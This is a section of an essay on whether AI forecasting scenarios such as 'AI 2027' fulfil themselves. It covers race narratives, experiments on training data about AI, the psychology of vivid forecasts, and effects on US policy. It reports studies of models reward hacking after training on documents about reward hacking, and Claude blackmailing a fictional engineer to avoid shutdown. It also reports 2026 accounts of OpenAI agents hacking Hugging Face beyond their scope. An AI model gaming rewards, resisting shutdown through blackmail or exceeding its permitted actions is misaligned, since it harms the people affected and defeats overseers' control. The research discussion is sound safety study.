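### Does the story of a US–China race encourage one?

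The strongest charge of self-fulfilment is against the story that the United States and China are racing to build superintelligence. Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* is one of its best-known versions. Critics argue that if American officials believe the story, they will cut safety rules and try to hold China back, and that Chinese leaders will notice, fear that a rival is about to gain lasting dominance, and start racing too.

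Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who researches AI governance, argues that the story was false when people began telling it, as Merton's definition requires. In a passage that *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes, he says that almost only people in the West promote the strong form of the story, and that the actual race to AGI is mostly between American companies. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a 2026 Transformer article by one of his co-authors, notes that China's main AI plan, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI or superintelligence and concentrates on spreading AI through the economy. The five-year plan of March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths" for general AI. The government has not pooled the country's computing power, a step the article calls necessary for a serious state effort.

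In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) agree that China does not appear to be racing, "at any rate in public", but warn that it may feel compelled to if the story of a race becomes widely believed. They think a race could lead to war or to a loss of human control over AI.

*Counter considerations on AI arms races* notes that advocates of racing usually reply that China would race whatever the United States did. In the terms used above, they think the curve is flat, so telling the story does no harm. They can add that public plans are poor evidence about a secret programme. Nobody outside the Chinese leadership can settle either point.

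There is better evidence that the story has had an effect in the United States than in China. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) documents how American politicians use the race as an argument against regulating AI. Senator Ted Cruz, for example, said the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, not to burden developers with "European-style regulations". But politicians who dislike regulation might have opposed it anyway. The American government also hasn't consistently acted as if it were in a race. Rendall and colleagues point out that it has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports and has allowed some sales of Nvidia's powerful H200 chips to China.

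The evidence for an effect on China is little more than an anecdote. At a 2025 conference in Shanghai, a Chinese participant remarked that the White House's AI Action Plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance, made life very hard for people in China who advocate safety guardrails. These accounts also don't independently confirm one another, because Rendall and colleagues cite Ó hÉigeartaigh's work and the Transformer article draws on a paper he co-wrote.

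The two halves of Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument are also in some tension. Transformer dates the American fear of losing an AI race to 2017. If China was still not racing in 2026, nine years of the race story had not been enough to start a race. The effect may be slow, or may appear only once American policy goes further, but so far the record counts more against a strong effect than for one. A single scenario's effect must be smaller still, since *Situational Awareness* came seven years into the story, and Chinese officials have more reason to react to a White House plan than to an essay. A frightening enough race story might even defeat itself by encouraging an agreement to avoid the race.

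### Do stories of hostile AI make AI worse?

A scenario can also influence AI systems without persuading any human reader, because companies train their models on internet text. In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous sample. In post-training, developers teach it how to behave. If the sample contains many descriptions of AI systems that deceive people and seize power, the model may learn to predict that an AI assistant acts that way, and then act that way itself. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment, where misalignment is behaviour that conflicts with the developers' intentions. *Consider keeping your threat models private* concludes that publishing descriptions of AI threats may make AI more likely to carry them out.

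Critics have objected that *AI 2027* could help bring about the misalignment it describes if later models train on it. Its publisher, the AI Futures Project, replied in 2025 with *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, which mainly argues that post-training matters much more than pretraining. Its example is Claude, which mostly behaves like the helpful assistant Anthropic trained it to be, even though internet text contains many AIs like the Terminator. The post also discusses *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, by Hu, Wright and colleagues, which studies models that get high scores through tricks that defeat a task's purpose. When a large model was trained on invented documents describing Claude as a reward hacker, its rate of reward hacking rose from 4.7% to 9.1%. Training on documents that described Claude as honest instead lowered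 the rate to 3.5%. Realistic post-training removed nearly all of the increase in the worst behaviour, but slight increases in milder forms remained.

The post also argues that one more story is "a drop in the ocean", and that companies could leave such stories out of their training data if they proved harmful. If bad stories make AI worse, good ones should make it better.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test in *Alignment Pretraining*. They pretrained four small models, varying only the text about AI, and then asked each model thousands of questions with two possible answers, one of them misaligned. They had an AI system write the questions from articles and textbooks on AI safety. One question was based on a passage in *AI 2027* in which an AI secretly plans to make its successor loyal to itself. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned answer before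 post-training.

| Text about AI in the training data | Questions from articles | Questions from textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of misbehaving AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The added stories made up about 1% of the training data. Good stories had a large effect, even on the textbook questions, which the stories did not cover. Bad stories had a small effect on the article questions and none on the textbook ones. Random guessing would give 50%, so the ordinary model's 45% may partly reflect confusion. Removing text about AI helped, but the filter removed general discussion of AI as well as text about hostile robots, so the result does not show that frightening stories were the cause.

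After post-training, and with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model still chose the misaligned answer 34% of the time, against 9% for the model trained with good stories. The effect of pretraining therefore lasted, contrary to what the AI Futures Project's main argument would suggest. But the model trained with bad stories now did better than the ordinary one, the opposite of what critics of scenarios fear. The models were far weaker than leading systems, and Tice and colleagues lacked the resources to repeat the training runs to check for chance variation.

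OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, tested the same documents on a model about the size of o4-mini. Models trained on good stories again did better than models trained on bad ones on questions like those of Tice and colleagues, but by a smaller margin. After training in reasoning, the difference mostly vanished in realistic conversations, and average scores were indistinguishable in tests where the model acted as an agent. In the conversation tests, models trained on either kind of story did as well as or better than a model trained on neither. One explanation OpenAI offers is that any discussion of alignment failures helps a model learn to avoid them.

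Anthropic's researchers give more weight to stories. In earlier tests, Claude 4 sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid shutdown. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) conclude that safety training had not covered such situations, so the model relied on what it had learned in pretraining, "most likely" from science fiction. A reader had made much the same objection in a comment on the AI Futures Project's post. When Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about Claude's principles and stories of admirable AI, its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. Anthropic was less cautious in public, naming "internet text that portrays AI as evil" as the original source, according to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*. The experiments support the idea that good stories can help, but they do not show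 that evil stories caused the blackmail, because a remedy can work without reversing the cause.

The 2026 results weaken the claim that post-training reliably overrides pretraining, but they barely weaken the "drop in the ocean" argument. Tice and colleagues added about five billion tokens (words or parts of words) of bad stories to the pretraining data, and the share of misaligned answers rose by at most six points. A scenario of 100,000 tokens is one fifty-thousandth of that amount. Even if readers wrote a thousand times as much about the scenario, the total would be only about a fiftieth of what Tice and colleagues added.

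There is more disagreement about future systems. The AI Futures Project expects pretraining to matter less as companies spend more of their computing power on post-training, which fits OpenAI's result. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger of Anthropic has raised the opposite possibility. Models that come to regard themselves as superhuman AIs may draw on online writing about superhuman AIs, which is much darker than online writing about chatbots. The experiments by Tice and colleagues and by OpenAI used models too weak to test this. If Hubinger is right, *AI 2027* would be more relevant than most texts, because it describes such systems in detail and with dates. The AI Futures Project concedes in a footnote that an AI might identify with the one in its story if the story proved "eerily accurate". In that case, developers could leave the scenario out of their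 training data, or add many more stories in which the AI behaves well.

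## Do vivid scenarios change what readers believe?

A scenario can change the future through its human readers only if at least some of them take it more seriously after reading it. Psychologists have studied how detail and imagination affect people's estimates of what will happen since the 1970s. Researchers have recently begun to test messages about AI in survey experiments.

### The forecasters in Istanbul

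The best-known experiment on scenarios took place at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, questioned 115 of the participants. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations sometime in 1983. The other group estimated the probability of a Russian invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations in 1983. The average estimate was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the suspension together with the invasion. (These are geometric means, which suit estimates that differ by factors of ten.)

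Those averages cannot both be right, because any 1983 with an invasion and a suspension is also a 1983 with a suspension. Under the conjunction rule, the probability of two events together is never higher than the probability of either one. Psychologists call it the conjunction effect when people judge the combination to be more likely than one of its parts. Tversky and Kahneman found this effect whenever they attached a plausible cause to an event.

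| Event | Who judged it | Event alone | Event with a cause added |
|---|---|---|---|
| US and Soviet Union suspend relations | Forecasters | 0.14% | 0.47%, after a Russian invasion of Poland |
| US oil consumption falls by 30% | Forecasters | 0.22% | 0.36%, with a dramatic rise in oil prices |
| A flood in North America drowns more than 1,000 people | Students | 2.2% | 3.1%, caused by a Californian earthquake |

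Their explanation is that people find it easier to judge how likely an effect would be if its cause occurred than how likely both are to occur. A break in relations would be quite likely after an invasion, and this raises people's estimate of the chance that both will happen.

Tversky and Kahneman thought that scenarios could stimulate the imagination, show that an outcome is feasible, or help set limits on its probability. But they warned that scenarios "can be highly misleading" as the main tool for estimating probabilities. An analyst can make a scenario more convincing by adding plausible causes and typical consequences, although each addition can only make the whole less likely.

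### Did the detail mislead the forecasters or inform them?

On a more charitable reading of the Istanbul result, forecasters who saw only the suspension may not have thought of Poland, where the government had imposed martial law the previous December. The mention of an invasion reminded the other group of a real route to a break in relations, so they sensibly gave higher estimates. No forecaster saw both questions, so none contradicted themselves. On this reading, the mistake was the first group's estimate of 0.14%, which was too low.

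This may well explain much of the gap. Tversky and Kahneman call the earthquake in the flood question "a reminder" of how such a flood could happen. Still, professional forecasters gave answers more than three times higher when someone else chose a detail for them. AI scenario writers also choose details for their readers, who get no reminder of the routes left out.

The charitable reading, that detail reminds readers of possibilities they had overlooked, also fails when the same person sees both the shorter and the more detailed statement. Tversky and Kahneman described a Mr F., picked at random from a health survey of men in British Columbia. They asked 115 students whether it was more probable that he had had a heart attack, or that he had had a heart attack and was over 55. The students could see both options, so the second could not have reminded them of anything they had overlooked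 when judging the first, yet 58% wrongly chose it. When the researchers changed the second option so that a different man, Mr G., was over 55, the share fell to 29%. About half of the errors therefore seem to have depended on the link between age and heart attacks, which made the two facts fit together as a story.

*AI 2027* can both inform and mislead the same reader. Someone who had never considered that companies might use AI to speed up AI research learns how progress could become very rapid, and may reasonably raise their estimate of the chance of superintelligence within a decade. But they would be making the students' mistake if they thought superintelligence was more likely to arrive after China steals a model than to arrive at all.

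### Five steps at 80%

Suppose a story has five steps, and each is 80% likely given that the earlier ones have happened. The chance of the whole story is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. With ten such steps, it would be about 11%. A reader who finds every step convincing should still expect at least one of them not to happen.

This is hard to feel while reading because the story is more likely than any single way it could go wrong, such as the crash, war or unrest in the AI Futures Project's example. The most likely failure, a break at the first step, has only a 20% chance. Tversky and Kahneman point out that scenarios favour outcomes that need a sequence of likely steps, such as the success of a careful plan, over equally probable outcomes that can happen in many unlikely ways, such as the plan's failure. A writer can tell the success as one good story but would need several weaker stories to cover the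 ways the plan could fail.

The 33% is the probability of the story, which may be much lower than the probability of its endpoint. If the endpoint is superintelligence by 2035, other routes may lead there too. Suppose that whenever the story breaks down, there is still a 40% chance of reaching the endpoint some other way. Then:

P(endpoint) = P(story) + P(not story) × P(endpoint if not story) = 0.33 + 0.67 × 0.40 ≈ 0.60

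A person can consistently believe that a scenario's story probably won't happen and that its ending probably will, because other events could lead to the same ending. In *AI 2027*, for example, China steals a model, but the fictional company could automate its research without the theft. A critic who multiplies the probabilities of a dozen steps and gets 2% has shown that the exact sequence is unlikely, which the scenario's authors would accept. To argue against the ending, the critic also has to estimate how likely the other routes are.

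Multiplying the probabilities of a scenario's steps can mislead in the opposite direction from vividness, by making the scenario seem too unlikely. Each probability has to assume that the earlier steps have happened. A critic who judges each step from today's position will usually get too low a figure, because AI is more likely to automate research if it has already automated programming. Dividing an event into enough steps can also make almost anything look improbable if no step is given a probability as high as 99%.

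### Imagining an event makes it seem likelier

The charitable reading of the Istanbul result assumes that the added detail contained information. In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) asked 97 undergraduates before the 1976 American presidential election to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. The instruction gave them almost no information about who would win, but students who imagined Carter winning rated his chances higher than did those who imagined Ford winning.

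In a second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team that had won the previous championship. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict that the team would be invited to a major bowl game, but the two groups' predictions of its season record did not differ. Some students in both experiments also had to explain the imagined event, which made no further difference. Carroll attributed the results to the availability heuristic, the tendency to judge an event more likely if it comes to mind easily. If that is right, a scenario can make an event seem more likely to a reader even when its causal reasoning contributes nothing.

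Vivid scenarios can mislead experts too. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who spent two decades scoring political experts' predictions, asked some of them to consider increasingly specific ways that events such as the break-up of Canada might unfold. According to the economics website Econlib (2006), the experts raised their probabilities for events that did not happen, and so became less accurate. Tetlock explained that as the plotlines became more vivid, "it becomes increasingly taxing to keep all the other logical possibilities in focus". The exercise most misled experts who draw on many ideas, whom Tetlock calls "foxes", when they worked on their own specialism. Dogmatism protected "hedgehogs", who rely on one big idea, because they tended to scoff at the odd possibilities.

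That comparison was somewhat unfair to scenarios, because any exercise that makes people consider change will do badly on questions where nothing changes. If Canada had broken up, the foxes might have looked like good forecasters.

*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes a large experiment in which scenarios did better. Forecasters were randomly assigned to no training or to about 45 minutes of either scenario training or probability training. Scenario training taught them to generate more possible futures, use decision trees and avoid some typical errors of scenario writers, such as predicting too much change or giving alternative outcomes probabilities that add up to more than 100%. Probability training taught them, among other things, to average several estimates and check how often similar events had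 happened before.

Over the first year's 85 questions, forecasters with scenario training were slightly more accurate than those with no training, and those with probability training were slightly more accurate still. Among people working alone, the average error in a question's first week was 0.44 without training, 0.41 with scenario training and 0.40 with probability training, on a scale from 0 (perfect) to 2 (worst possible). Overconfident forecasts can score very badly on this measure: a forecast of 90% scores 0.02 if the event happens and 1.62 if it doesn't. Less overconfidence may therefore explain some of the improvement, but the average error doesn't show how much.

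Mellers and colleagues trained forecasters to produce several futures and to check that the probabilities made sense together. Someone who reads a single published scenario does neither, and is more like Carroll's students. Shell's planners always gave managers more than one future for a similar reason.

### Dropping the "if"

The philosopher Alfred Nordmann noticed a related problem in writing about the ethics of nanotechnology. An author begins with something that might happen ("if this technology becomes possible...") and moves on to a consequence that seems to demand a response now. By then, readers have stopped treating the beginning as only a possibility. Nordmann called this a "radical foreshortening of the conditional". *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026) applies the phrase to warnings that AI could cause human extinction.

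A scenario might claim that if AI automates AI research by 2028, governments will have only months to react. If the condition has a 20% probability and the consequence is 90% likely once it is met, the chance of both is 18%. A reader who forgets the condition will plan as though the consequence were 90% likely. Tversky and Kahneman suggested that a very similar mistake explained the Istanbul estimates, with people substituting the probability of the effect given the cause for the probability of both. But nobody seems to have measured how often readers of long scenarios make this mistake.

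The criticism that readers forget a scenario is hypothetical applies to some AI scenarios more than others. The Citrini memo on 2028 invites this mistake most, because it reports an imagined crisis as news that has already happened, although it says at the start that it is not a prediction. Lifland's complaint that readers of *AI 2027* fixed on the year is a weaker example, because *AI 2027* did treat 2027 as the most likely year.

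A response can still be right even when people forget the "if" behind it. An 18% chance of having only months to react may be reason enough for a government to prepare, particularly if preparing is cheap. Nordmann's point matters most when the proposed response is expensive or would do harm if the condition never came true. Readers can avoid forgetting the "if" by estimating how likely the condition is before they read about its consequences.

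Bareis and colleagues also argue that imagined futures draw attention away from the present. They reviewed 81 papers on existential risk from AI, found many bold claims with little support, and recommended paying more attention to how people use and control AI. They searched in September 2024 and included only peer-reviewed papers, so their review does not cover *AI 2027* or *Situational Awareness*. Two political scientists have tested the claim about attention, which is easier to test than Nordmann's point about conditionals.

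### What messages about AI do to beliefs

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 people in total, most of them American and the rest British. Some participants read five news headlines with short opening texts about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read headlines about immediate harms such as bias, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten all the headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep their tone consistent.

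The headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. These shifts are small, about 6 or 7% of the length of the scale. Ratings on a ten-point version of the question in the third experiment also rose by 0.31, but this increase was not statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests they ran.

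The experiments found no consistent evidence that reading about existential risk distracts people from AI's immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a borderline significant result after correction. In the larger third experiment, they rated it 0.11 points higher, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. Whatever they had read, participants thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones. This is good evidence about headlines, but a scenario that takes hours to read could hold people's attention for longer and might crowd out other concerns more.

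Longer texts seem to change some beliefs and not others. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms changes people's views, and found little sign that it does. In the same study, 97 people read a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts from three articles on catastrophic risks from AI, and afterward they took a more negative view of AI's effect on society. The Bayes factor for that shift was about 147,000, meaning that the answers were that many times more probable if views had changed than if they had not. The readers also became less confident that testing can make AI safe, with a Bayes factor of 37. Their views on whether AI would replace human workers stayed about the same. The result was inconclusive on whether people could lose control of AI, perhaps the question closest to the packet's subject.

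Hou and colleagues compared the Doomsday readers only with their own earlier answers, not with people who had read something else. The questions about safety testing were also different before and after the reading, so some of the change in those answers may come from the questions. The question about AI's overall effect on society was the same both times, so that result is more reliable.

A live argument had a larger effect on newcomers than on experts. In March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he co-wrote. The physicist Greg Kestin then presented counterarguments. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers of 89 people who completed surveys before and after. Their average estimate of the chance that AI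 would cause extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power, if companies carried on developing it largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 15 people who had known only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them.

We can't tell from these numbers how the general public would respond. Only people interested enough to attend took part, about half of the audience did not complete both surveys, and there was no comparison group. Some may have given higher answers because they had just spent an hour hearing that higher answers were right. Soares also had a stake in the result. The talk's effect on newcomers also doesn't settle how familiarity and concern are related. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found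 that those least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophic risk. This could be because learning about the subject raises concern, or because people who are already concerned learn more about it.

### Worry and policy preferences

Scenario authors often give dates, and Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested whether an early date alarms people more than a late one. In March 2024, they divided 2,440 American adults into four groups. Three groups read that experts expected AI capable of replacing workers in many professions by 2026, by 2030 or by 2060, and a control group read no date. According to the abstract in UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), the nearer dates generally did not make people more concerned about losing jobs than the later one. Taken together, though, the three groups that read a forecast were more concerned about unemployment caused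 by technology than the control group.

UC Merced's press release, *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), adds that only the 2060 forecast raised worry about job loss by a statistically significant amount. Menon and Zhang suggested that people may have found that forecast more believable than one of imminent disruption. If so, a scenario with a startlingly early date may convince fewer readers than one with a later date. But in March 2024, AI that could replace software engineers within two years sounded much stranger than it does now, so a new experiment might get a different result.

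The forecasts had essentially no effect on support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or government money for retraining. Menon and Zhang read this as a sign that beliefs about automation are hard to change. Another possibility is that many people had already made up their minds about such policies. Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026), who surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, found widespread pessimism about AI's effect on jobs and substantial demand for government action. People who already hold these views have little reason to answer differently after reading a forecast.

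A personal story can make a risk feel closer than an ordinary story does, but this does not reliably change policy views either. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built a system in which people write a story about their own lives under some future event, with an AI suggesting the next few words. They tested it on cuts to science funding (1,007 people) and a cyberattack on satellites (894 people). Some participants instead read an expert's story on the same subject, and others used the system to write about something unrelated.

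Writing a personal story made the risk feel closer than reading the expert's story did, by 0.36 standard deviations for science funding and 0.38 for satellites. A standard deviation measures how much people's answers typically vary, and a third of one is a modest effect. The effect on policy views was larger for satellites, where the personal story increased support for spending and protection by 0.54 standard deviations more than the expert's story did. For science funding the difference was 0.16, and the personal story did not increase support by a statistically significant amount more than writing about something unrelated.

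Ashkinaze and colleagues expected more change on satellites because the subject is less polarising. But they measured policy views with seven questions in the satellite experiment and two in the other, which could explain part of the difference. In the science experiment, the personal story changed policy views mainly among people who said they knew little about the subject. If that pattern holds for AI, scenarios should influence opinion most on questions few people have considered, such as how well companies protect their models from theft, and least on familiar ones such as jobs.

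### The missing experiment

Nobody appears to have published a randomised test of a full AI scenario such as *AI 2027*. The closest is a very small experiment in the LessWrong post *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates*, in which 42 people from a Telegram channel estimated the chances of four kinds of cooperation between the United States and China. About half of them first imagined being the American president and learning of a Chinese breakthrough in AI. This may have raised their estimates, the opposite of what people who fear a self-fulfilling race would expect, but with about 21 people in each group, only a very large effect would stand out from chance.

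Reports from people who chose to read *AI 2027* can't show whether it changes beliefs, because those who finish a long scenario probably found it plausible to begin with. A proper test would randomly assign people to read the whole scenario, a dry summary of the same claims and evidence, or a text on another subject. Comparing the first two groups would show what the storytelling adds. The researchers would need to ask separately about the story and its endpoint, since a reader can reasonably become more confident in the endpoint without believing the story. They would also need to ask again some weeks later, because a change of mind that fades within days would matter much less to a government or an electorate.

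## Have AI scenarios changed what governments discuss and do?

Survey experiments can't show what happens when a vice president reads a scenario, so the only evidence is the public record of interviews, hearings, bills and official reports. People who cite this record often confuse two effects. Agenda-setting means getting people with power to discuss a subject, while persuasion means getting them to believe or decide something in particular. The political scientist Bernard Cohen wrote in 1963 that the press often fails to tell people what to think but is very good at telling them what to think about. A scenario may work the same way. An official could read *AI 2027*, start to worry about losing control of AI, and conclude that the United States must build it faster than China. The scenario would then have set the agenda without persuading the official of its argument.

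### A ladder of evidence

The evidence for claims that a scenario influenced a government varies widely in strength. The table lists the kinds of evidence from weakest to strongest and shows the strongest kind that each case in this section has.

| What an official does | What this leaves open | Cases that get this far |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions the document | Whether the official has read it | White House adviser Sriram Krishnan on *AI 2027* |
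| Has read it or worked with it | Whether it changed anything | Vice President JD Vance on *AI 2027*; British officials and their own government's scenarios; Canadian officials at a scenario workshop |
| Repeats its terms | Where the official got them | Members of Congress who want a "Manhattan Project" for AI, as in *Situational Awareness* |
| Adopts its proposal | Whether the official would have done so anyway | A US commission's 2024 call for such a project, in part |
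| Says it changed a decision | Whether the official is candid and remembers correctly | None |

*AI 2040* is missing because no senior official appears to have discussed it by name in public.

Officials can repeat a scenario document's terms without having read it, after hearing them from a colleague who hadn't read it either. The strongest evidence of influence is a politician crediting a report for a decision, but politicians may credit a respected report for a decision they had already made. If officials never mention a document, that is little evidence that it didn't influence them, because they rarely list what they read.

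An idea's distinctiveness matters as much as how far up the ladder the case gets. If an official repeats a phrase that hundreds of people were already using, its appearance in a scenario is weak evidence that the scenario influenced the official. A rare phrase, or a proposal with unusual parts, is much stronger evidence.

### Vance and *AI 2027*

The clearest evidence that a senior official has read an AI scenario comes from May 2025. In *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*, the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat (2025) questioned Kokotajlo about the forecast for 2027. Later that month, Vance told Douthat in an interview that he had read the paper by the man Douthat "had on", though he had not listened to the podcast. Vance did not name the paper, but Kokotajlo's appearance makes it fairly certain which one he meant. Axios' *First look* (2026) also names Vance as a reader of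 the scenario.

Douthat then asked whether the US government could take a pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance called it a good question and said he didn't know, because China might carry on while the United States stopped.

Readers who wanted the scenario to build support for a pause disagreed about this answer. Some saw it as a failure because Vance had turned a story about losing control of AI into one about losing to China. Others thought it a remarkable success that a vice president had treated a pause as conceivable, since US policymakers had seen technology as a contest with China for years before *AI 2027* appeared.

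"I don't know" is a softer position than the one Vance took at an AI summit in Paris that February, two months before the scenario came out, when he said that the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". But he made the Paris remark in a prepared speech to foreign governments and the later one in a long conversation with a sympathetic columnist, so the setting could explain the difference. *Politicians need to take AI progress seriously*, a Slow Boring column, criticised Vance's answers in that interview for offering an abstract case for AI's benefits and not really engaging with specific questions about its downsides. Two months after the interview, the White House published its AI Action Plan, which opens by declaring a race.

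The interview therefore shows that Vance read the scenario and could discuss its subject, but not that he changed his mind about policy. In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, the critic Gary Marcus claims a much larger influence, writing that "we have been building our world around a fantasy". His evidence that officials took the scenario seriously is Vance's remark and a complaint from Krishnan, who felt misled when the authors' dates moved. Neither shows that a government based any policy on the scenario.

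### A hearing that named no scenario

The next month, a House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) held a hearing on AI. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* described the members' questions as showing a level of awareness "unthinkable just months ago". *AI 2027* had come out 12 weeks earlier and may have contributed to this awareness, but the timing alone doesn't show that it did.

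The transcript of *Algorithms and Authoritarians*, a 2025 hearing of the House Select Committee on the CCP, gives little support for the idea that AI scenarios have changed what governments discuss. In an hour and 40 minutes, no member or witness named *AI 2027* or *Situational Awareness*. Members mentioned other things that had alarmed them. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, played a clip from *The Matrix* and cited a report that OpenAI's chief scientist had wanted to build a bunker before releasing AGI. Neal Dunn, a Republican, asked about the experiment in which Claude tried to blackmail an engineer. He had read about it in a newsletter by Jack Clark of Anthropic, one of the witnesses. Several members brought up DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose model had impressed American developers that January.

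One exchange closely resembled the scenario's plot. Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, said he understood that AI systems would soon conduct their own research and development, sometimes in ways people can't control. Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official who now works for an AI policy group, replied that an AI able to build its own successors would be a "very clear red line". Both *AI 2027* and *Situational Awareness* center on companies automating their own research. But AI companies were openly working toward this, and Clark told the hearing to expect extremely powerful AI by late 2026 or early 2027. Moran could have learned of the idea from a scenario, a company or his staff.

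At the same hearing, Clark asked members to imagine powerful AI as a "country of geniuses in a data center", a phrase from "Machines of Loving Grace", an essay by Amodei, the chief executive of Clark's company. Beall repeated the phrase and credited Clark, but no committee member repeated it. If this is typical, an essay's terms reach government mostly through people who go there to promote them, and counting how often the terms occur in hearings would partly measure who was invited.

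### *Situational Awareness* and the Manhattan Project

*Situational Awareness*, which Aschenbrenner published in June 2024, describes in its last chapters the US government taking charge of the effort to build AGI, much as it took charge of the atomic bomb. In November 2024 the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress set up to advise it on relations with China, published its annual report. The report's first recommendation was that Congress establish and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI.

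The commission wanted the government to treat AGI as a national goal and to reach it before China. Aschenbrenner had already made the same argument, so he may have persuaded the commissioners. Such a recommendation would have looked eccentric in an official report two years earlier.

The commission's proposal matches *Situational Awareness* less closely in its details. Aschenbrenner expected the leading labs to merge into a single secure project under government control. The commission proposed long-term contracts and funding for AI, cloud and data centre companies, along with priority for their supplies, which would leave the companies separate and privately owned. The shared "Manhattan Project" label is also weak evidence of influence, because Americans have proposed Manhattan Projects for cancer, energy and much else. The economist Samuel Hammond called for a Manhattan Project for AI safety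 in Politico in May 2023, more than a year before *Situational Awareness*. The commission also studies competition with China, so it was likely to see AI as a contest to win even without the essay.

To show that the essays caused the recommendation, a researcher would need evidence from inside the commission, such as a draft that cites them or a commissioner who recalls taking the idea from them. A feature of the recommendation that only Aschenbrenner had proposed would be even stronger evidence. Without any of this, it is unclear whether his essays were among the reasons the commission recommended something like his proposal.

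The idea had spread by the 2025 hearing. Ritchie Torres, a Democrat, told the committee that the United States should pursue AI dominance with the "fierce urgency of the Manhattan Project", and said the first country to reach superintelligence would probably emerge as the superpower of the century. Zach Nunn, a Republican, called AI "the Manhattan Project of our generation". Torres asked Clark whether the comparison was false. Clark said it partly was, because private companies had built frontier AI, but he agreed with it on keeping the essential resources, energy and computing power, inside the country.

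If Aschenbrenner's ideas reached Torres, they might have come through the commission, AI companies or the essays themselves. But the members took up the urgency and the rivalry. Dubach's check found that the predicted merger of the labs had not happened, and talk of a Manhattan Project is so far much more common than any step toward one.

### *AI 2040* and the alarms of 2026

The AI Futures Project wrote *AI 2040* as a recommendation, so whether it persuades people is a fair test of it, though not of *AI 2027*. In Axios's July 2026 report on the launch, Kokotajlo said it was good to recommend the right thing even to an audience that is "probably not going to listen".

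Within weeks Congress was paying far more attention to losing control of AI than it had in 2025, but for other reasons. That summer OpenAI admitted that its AI models had gone out of control and hacked Hugging Face, a large online repository of AI models and code. On 23 July, two weeks after *AI 2040* appeared, Moran and the Democrat Ted Lieu introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the government order the shutdown of dangerous AI systems. According to *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026), an article posted by Lieu's office, they acted in light of OpenAI's admission. Moran had asked his question about automated AI research a year earlier, so his interest predated the hack.

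In September an Anthropic researcher resigned and warned that people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that the warning had "jolted awake" some lawmakers. The bill was already in the works, and its sponsors included Ted Cruz, who had earlier argued that beating China meant sparing developers from European-style rules. A day later, *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reported that Anthropic insiders had alarmed Congress. Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation into the Hugging Face attack, which the Washington Examiner's *Josh Hawley opens investigation into OpenAI agents hacking Hugging Face* also linked to the researcher's warning.

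These cases are easier to trace than any scenario's influence, because reporters and the lawmakers themselves named the trigger within days. They also suggest that scenarios, which describe possible events at fictional companies, compete with actual hacks and resignations, which give politicians a real company to blame.

Kokotajlo testified to Hawley's subcommittee on 30 September. His spoken statement, which he posted as *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, mentioned neither *AI 2027* nor *AI 2040* but told much of the same story. He said Anthropic and OpenAI are racing to automate AI research and put their chance of succeeding by the end of 2028 at about 50%. His main example was the Hugging Face attack, in which about a thousand AIs went ahead with actions they knew were out of scope. He asked for much more transparency from AI companies, and for the government to push them to use less of their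 computing power for AI research, for example 10% instead of about half.

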